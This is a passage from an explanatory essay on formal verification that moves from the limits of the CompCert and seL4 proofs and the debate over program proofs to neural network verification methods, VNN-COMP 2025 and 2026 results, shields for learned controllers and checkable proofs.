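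Testing with Csmith led to more than 325 bug reports in three years. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts without a proof, and none were found in the verified middle of the compiler, where the optimisations happen. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code bug, after about six years of processor time spent trying.

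They also found a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. For a function with a lot of local data, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can hold nothing below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof could not rule out the error. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert depends partly on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

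### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 team stated its assumptions openly. Besides a correct compiler, the 2009 proof by Klein and colleagues relied on the following:

- Boot code. About 1,200 lines of C prepare the kernel when the computer starts. The proof shows that every system call preserves the invariants, but it assumes that the boot code establishes them in the first place.
- Assembly code. It handles tasks such as entering and leaving the kernel.
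- Hardware. The processor has to work as its manual describes, so the proof doesn't cover overheating or tampering.
- Caches and address translation. Processors keep copies of recently used data and memory addresses, and the kernel has to clear them at the right times. The proof assumes that it does.
- Devices. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that they don't.

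The later proof about the binary code removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof for xv6 covers more, starting with the computer switched off and including a disk controller that writes directly to memory. It therefore doesn't have to assume that the boot code is correct, but it depends on a more detailed hardware model, which could be wrong.

Some attacks use physical effects that the model leaves out. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, recover secret data by measuring how long memory accesses take. A proof that every system call returns the right result doesn't rule them out, because its model doesn't include access times.

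### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Computer scientists and philosophers debated these limits long before anyone had verified a kernel. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are too long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought the message would justify little confidence. They added that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up, and that requirements start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must be informal too.

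Dijkstra dismissed the article as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and that a vote can't decide which. Lamport was right, but his point doesn't explain how anyone could know that a 20,000-line proof contains no mistake.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, whose rules are true by definition, but no proof can guarantee how it behaves on a physical machine, because that is an empirical question. In a joint letter, ten computer scientists called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the same is true of all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations for a bridge describe a model of the bridge,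 and people go wrong only if they confuse the model with the bridge.

People have confused a proof about a chip's design with a proof about the physical chip. In the 1980s, the British defence ministry's researchers designed a microprocessor called Viper and promoted it as formally proved. Avra Cohn, who carried out part of the proof, warned that nobody can prove a physical chip correct and that the proof didn't reach down to the level of the circuits. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed Viper, sued the ministry over its claims, but the company went out of business before the case came to trial.

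Machine checking has largely answered the objection that nobody reads the proofs. The checker rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025). Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took experts months to verify. Claude's far longer formal version includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but nobody has to read them to trust the proof. The objection that programs keep changing is also much weaker now that agents can repair proofs within hours.

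The objection about informal requirements remains, and so does Fetzer's. Tests on real hardware can provide evidence that a model is accurate, but a proof checker can't. People still need to read the definitions, and the kernel bugs of 2026 showed that they need to examine the checker too. These parts still need the social process that De Millo and his co-authors described. Keles points out that CompCert and seL4 went through extensive peer review and that other researchers built on them. He guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand since then. Reviewers can't give all of it the same attention.

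Some organisations now audit claims of formal verification. When a company announced proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence of its computations, the Ethereum Foundation compared the announcement with the Lean code and listed what the code proves and what it assumes. The audit began with the axioms, which Lean's kernel accepts without proof.

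## What carried over to neural networks and what did not

A trained neural network is in some ways a much simpler program than seL4 or CPython. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network has no pointers, and most networks that researchers verify have no loops. Solvers, relaxations and abstract domains therefore work on networks with few changes. Verification is hard because networks have so many neurons and because most of their tasks have no precise specification.

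### The verification problem and its complexity

The usual problem is to prove that a network's output meets a linear condition for every input in a box. The box sets a lower and an upper bound on each input value. For example, an image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The box might contain every picture that differs from a certain photo of a cat by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel value. The condition is then that the score for "cat" stays above all the others.

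Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in the box whose output is in an undesired set. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem this way. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this search is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is in NP because a computer can check a solution quickly. Once we know which neurons are active, meaning that their input is positive, every ReLU becomes linear and we can search for a matching input with a linear program.

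To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can translate 3-SAT into it. Each true/false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network has one hidden layer:

- For a clause such as (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), one neuron computes ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause is true.
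- For each variable x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Their difference is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these differences, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. So even networks with a single hidden layer can be hard to verify. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses 100 such networks to look for bugs in verifiers, because the organisers know in advance which formulas are satisfiable.

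### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that y ≤ 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both sums, [0, 2] for both neurons and [0, 4] for y, so it can't prove the claim. It treats the two sums as independent, although x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both be 2.

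A linear relaxation keeps part of this relation. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the smallest convex set that contains its graph is a triangle:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the last line becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for both neurons gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y is at most 3, which is better but still not enough. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, the relaxation allows y = 3, while the network outputs 2.

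Splitting into cases completes the proof. If the first neuron is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2. If the first neuron is active, the relaxation of the second neuron still allows y = 3, so we split the second neuron too. With both active, y = 2x₁, and with only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at (1, 1).

| Step | Upper bound on y | Where the idea comes from |
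|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | interval arithmetic, abstract interpretation |
| Triangles | 3 | linear programming, convex relaxation |
| Splitting on neurons | 2 | branch and bound, DPLL |

We can also give the whole problem to a MILP solver. Each neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2a
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

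When a is 1, these constraints force h = z, and when a is 0, they force h = 0. The solver then maximises h₁ + h₂. If a can be any number from 0 to 1, adding the last two lines gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the triangle again. The solver therefore starts from the bound of 3 and branches on the a's, as we did by hand. The constant 2 comes from the bounds on z. Tighter bounds would give a smaller triangle, so verifiers put a lot of work into bounding every hidden neuron.

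### Bound propagation, joint bounds and clause learning

We derived the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 without an LP solver, by replacing each ReLU with a linear bound and substituting backwards until only the inputs were left. This method, linear bound propagation, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs fast on the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train networks, and a tool can process many branches at once.

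If a neuron has a negative weight in the next layer, the method needs a lower bound on it. The line αz is a valid lower bound for any α from 0 to 1, but some choices give tighter results. In the example, α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3 on h₁ − h₂, and α = 0 gives 2, which is the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the values of α by gradient ascent, much as a network learns its weights. A bad choice makes the final bound looser but still valid, as with the multipliers in weak duality.

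Triangles treat each neuron separately, which limits their precision however well a tool tunes them. A joint inequality such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would prove the claim in the example without splitting, but computing joint bounds for all the neurons of a large network takes too long. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them for only a few neurons, chosen with the heuristics that tools use to decide where to split. With these bounds, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries about classifiers of handwritten digits, in 17% less time.

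NeuralSAT adds clause learning, using the DPLL(T) design from SMT solving. It treats "neuron 1 is active" as a true/false variable and uses bound propagation as the theory solver. In the example, it would look for an input with y > 2.5. If it assumes neuron 1 is inactive, bound propagation shows that y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5, so it learns that neuron 1 must be active. It learns the same about neuron 2. When both are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so no counterexample exists. In a network with thousands of neurons, a learned clause about three of them can rule out the same combination in the rest of the search.

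Researchers first tried these ideas separately. Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex with their NP-completeness proof. It extended the simplex method to ReLU constraints and split a neuron into cases only when necessary. AI2, from ETH Zurich in 2018, applied abstract interpretation with zonotopes to image classifiers. It could handle larger networks than Reluplex, but it could fail to prove a true property.

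### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

The two latest competition reports are *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had more benchmarks in 2026, so its highest possible total rose from 1,600 in 2025 to 2,400.

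| Tool | 2025: score | Solved | Wrong | 2026: score | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

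α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. Both reports observe that the best tools now use the same recipe, linear bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound. Clause learning has helped less here than in SAT solving. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 but fourth in 2026. The winner does use a related idea, though, since it derives cutting planes from its branch-and-bound search.

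Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came within 3% of the winner's score with no detected errors. The winning tool builds on years of published research, which Vibecheck could borrow from.

The results of another newcomer, SuperSimple, show that many of the problems are easy. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and stops if that fails. It still solved 1,551 problems, 1,007 of them by finding a counterexample.

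The "wrong" columns count missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a tool outside the table, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the organisers include the networks built from 3-SAT formulas and a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

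In 2025 the organisers discovered that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. When they accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, CORA's wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19. This tolerance can penalise correct proofs, because some of the accepted inputs do not violate the property. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted against another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance.

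Many network verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with real numbers, but the actual network rounds, so the guarantee may not hold for it. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Urban and Miné concluded from the tools used in aviation that safety-critical software needs methods that are also sound for floating-point arithmetic, a standard that many network verifiers would not yet meet.

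### From ACAS Xu to frontier models

The best measure of progress is ACAS Xu, a benchmark that Reluplex made famous. Its 45 networks come from a version of ACAS X for drones and advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. Verifying the original properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems, with a time limit of less than two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

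The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but the difficulty of verification depends more on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the box. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more neurons can switch, which makes it harder to verify without changing what it computes.

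Language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16, and some open-weight models now have about a trillion. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Each such product needs a relaxation like the McCormick bounds. One benchmark in the competition has two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is over two million times as large. The designers gave these networks few layers and attention heads to make them verifiable, and the networks classify only about 60% of test pictures correctly. Work on larger transformers has started. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers released a paper on ZonoGPT, a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

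Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. In the 2026 report, one network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of all test pictures that the answer stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network classified only 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5%. Even with networks trained for this purpose, 5% of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

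### Networks that control physical systems

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, so verifying a single output isn't enough. Tools for hybrid systems bound the network's possible outputs for the current set of states, then bound the vehicle's motion until the network's next output, and repeat.

The enclosure must record how the output depends on the state. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller moves the vehicle by −x, which brings it to 0. If the tool records only that the move lies between −1 and 1, its computed range for the new position is −2 to 2. Bounding the output by linear functions of x avoids this overestimate. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the α,β-CROWN team, combines such bounds with Taylor models of the vehicle's motion.

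Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's friendly competition for such systems, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took on 12 benchmarks. The controllers are tiny:

| Benchmark | Controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake |
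| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers | one controller must keep every variable between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | reach a small target region within 10 seconds |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | avoid near mid-air collisions |

The starting conditions are narrow too. In the cruise control benchmark, each car's initial speed can vary by only 0.2. One of the tools, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, but the benchmarks specify decisions at fixed intervals, so its results apply to slightly different systems.

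If the environment is a finite Markov decision process, the size of the network hardly affects how hard a trained policy is to verify. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same state turns the process into a Markov chain. The checker only has to run the network once in each reachable state, record its choice, and solve the equations for the chain. The tool COOL-MC combines trained policies with the model checker Storm this way. The usual limits on the number of states and the accuracy of the probabilities still apply.

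A shield keeps the system safe whatever the network does. To build one, the designer solves the same kind of game as in reactive synthesis, computing all states from which the controller can avoid danger forever. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of this set.

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves that many metres. Stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres, so the shield allows an action only if it leaves at least that much room at the new speed. Say the cart is 3 metres from the wall at speed 2, and the network chooses to speed up. The cart would move 3 metres and reach the wall at speed 3, so the shield blocks this action. It allows the cart to keep its speed, because that leaves 1 metre, just enough to stop.

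A shield needs no proof about the network, so it works with networks of any size. But its guarantee depends on the model of the cart and on knowing the true distance. If another network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network as well. The shield also doesn't ensure that the cart does anything useful. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 on shields, model checking, reachability and other formal methods for machine learning. It finds that few of these methods have been tried under realistic conditions, and that scaling them to large models is still a problem.

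*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project that used a real vehicle, an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables using sonar. Its developers verified both the networks that interpret the sonar images and parts of the control loop. They also added monitors that check the robot's behaviour while it runs.

### Loop invariants and separation logic

Loop invariants are central to program verification, but verifying a feed-forward network does not require them, because data passes through each layer only once. They become useful again when the network controls something, because the control loop runs indefinitely.

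In a VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve, a network represents the invariant, and the verifier has to check that the invariant is inductive and excludes every unsafe state. The 12 problems have two to six state variables and networks with up to 4,000 parameters. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, proving six invariants and refuting six. Another benchmark uses Lyapunov functions, which have to decrease as a drone moves, much as a loop variant has to decrease as a loop runs. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so that the tools can handle the problems.

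Language models have a loop too, because each word they produce becomes part of the next input. But it is hard to see what a useful invariant over all possible texts would be.

Separation logic has transferred even less. The frame rule saves work because a procedure usually touches only a few memory cells. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it, so the footprint is the entire layer and the frame is empty. A proof can still be divided by layers. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method based on assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the conclusion about one part of the network becomes the assumption for the next. This resembles Hoare's sequence rule more than separation logic, and the conditions between the parts must be precise enough for the final proof to succeed.

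### Specifications for learned tasks

The lack of specifications is a deeper obstacle than the number of neurons. Nobody can define which arrays of pixels contain a cat as precisely as we can define a sorted list, which is largely why we train networks for the task. Without that definition, refinement has no abstract program to start from. The robustness condition for the cat photo is a substitute that requires only that similar pictures get the same answer, so a network that labels every picture a cat would satisfy it.

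Complete or nearly complete specifications do exist for some networks, mainly those that approximate a known calculation. Some databases use a small network to predict where a record is stored, and the specification is that the prediction is never off by more than a fixed amount. Networks that plan the flow of electricity must produce plans within the physical limits of the power grid. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Their specifications require, for example, that the estimate changes in the right direction when an input changes. Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems in 2026, finding 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

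For images, researchers can use a second network to describe the inputs. In one benchmark, a generator network draws a road scene with a car at a given distance, and the network under test estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network, which can have up to 68 million parameters but has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems in 2026, proving eight properties and refuting twelve. The proofs cover every picture the generator can draw, but real roads may look different.

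A similar benchmark for text covers questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?" Its designers generated variations of each sentence, some with a language model, converted them to vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then proves that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the much larger network that converts sentences to vectors, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

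Refinement between two networks is more promising, because the original network can serve as the specification. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks at once. A verifier could therefore check that a compressed network's outputs always stay within a certain distance of the original's. Such a proof would not rule out mistakes that the compressed network inherits from the original.

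### CEGAR, temporal logic and checkable proofs

CEGAR worked for Windows device drivers because only a few flags mattered. In a network, most neurons contribute a little to the output, so it is harder to find parts to ignore.

The usual way to abstract a network is to merge neurons with similar ranges. CORA does this by removing the merged neurons and adding an interval to the next layer to cover everything they could have contributed. Removing h₁ from the worked example gives y = h₂ plus a value between 0 and 2. The new network is smaller, but its upper bound on y is 4, so the verifier finds a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 2.5. Refinement then has to restore h₁, which undoes the reduction. Merging works better when many neurons are nearly constant. Elboher and colleagues report that it makes CORA faster, although the description of CORA's 2026 competition entry mentions only zonotopes,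 splitting and a method for narrowing down the unsafe inputs.

A classifier doesn't need temporal logic, because a single run has only an input and an output, but temporal logic is useful for the system around the network. In the project on capturing space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements for the robot arm in a restricted form of English with a precise temporal meaning. They checked the design in Dafny, then added monitors to the running system. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had inserted on purpose. The requirements cover things such as collisions and grip force, so they don't need a definition of what the camera should recognise.

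Proof assistants are a poor match for trained weights because there is usually no argument that a person or an agent could formalise for why the network works. They can prove that software runs a given network correctly, but such a proof doesn't show whether the network's answers are right. A more practical goal is for verifiers, like SAT solvers, to write out proofs that a small program can check.

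Marabou can already do this. Its proof is a tree with a branch for each case, and each branch ends in a contradiction between linear constraints, which Farkas multipliers can certify. The proof for the worked example would need only three branches, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Marabou also has to turn off some of its optimisations while it records a proof.

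Elboher and colleagues want to shorten these proofs by merging neurons first. One part of the proof would show that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other would show that it over-approximates the original. They published the design in 2025, without experiments. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.
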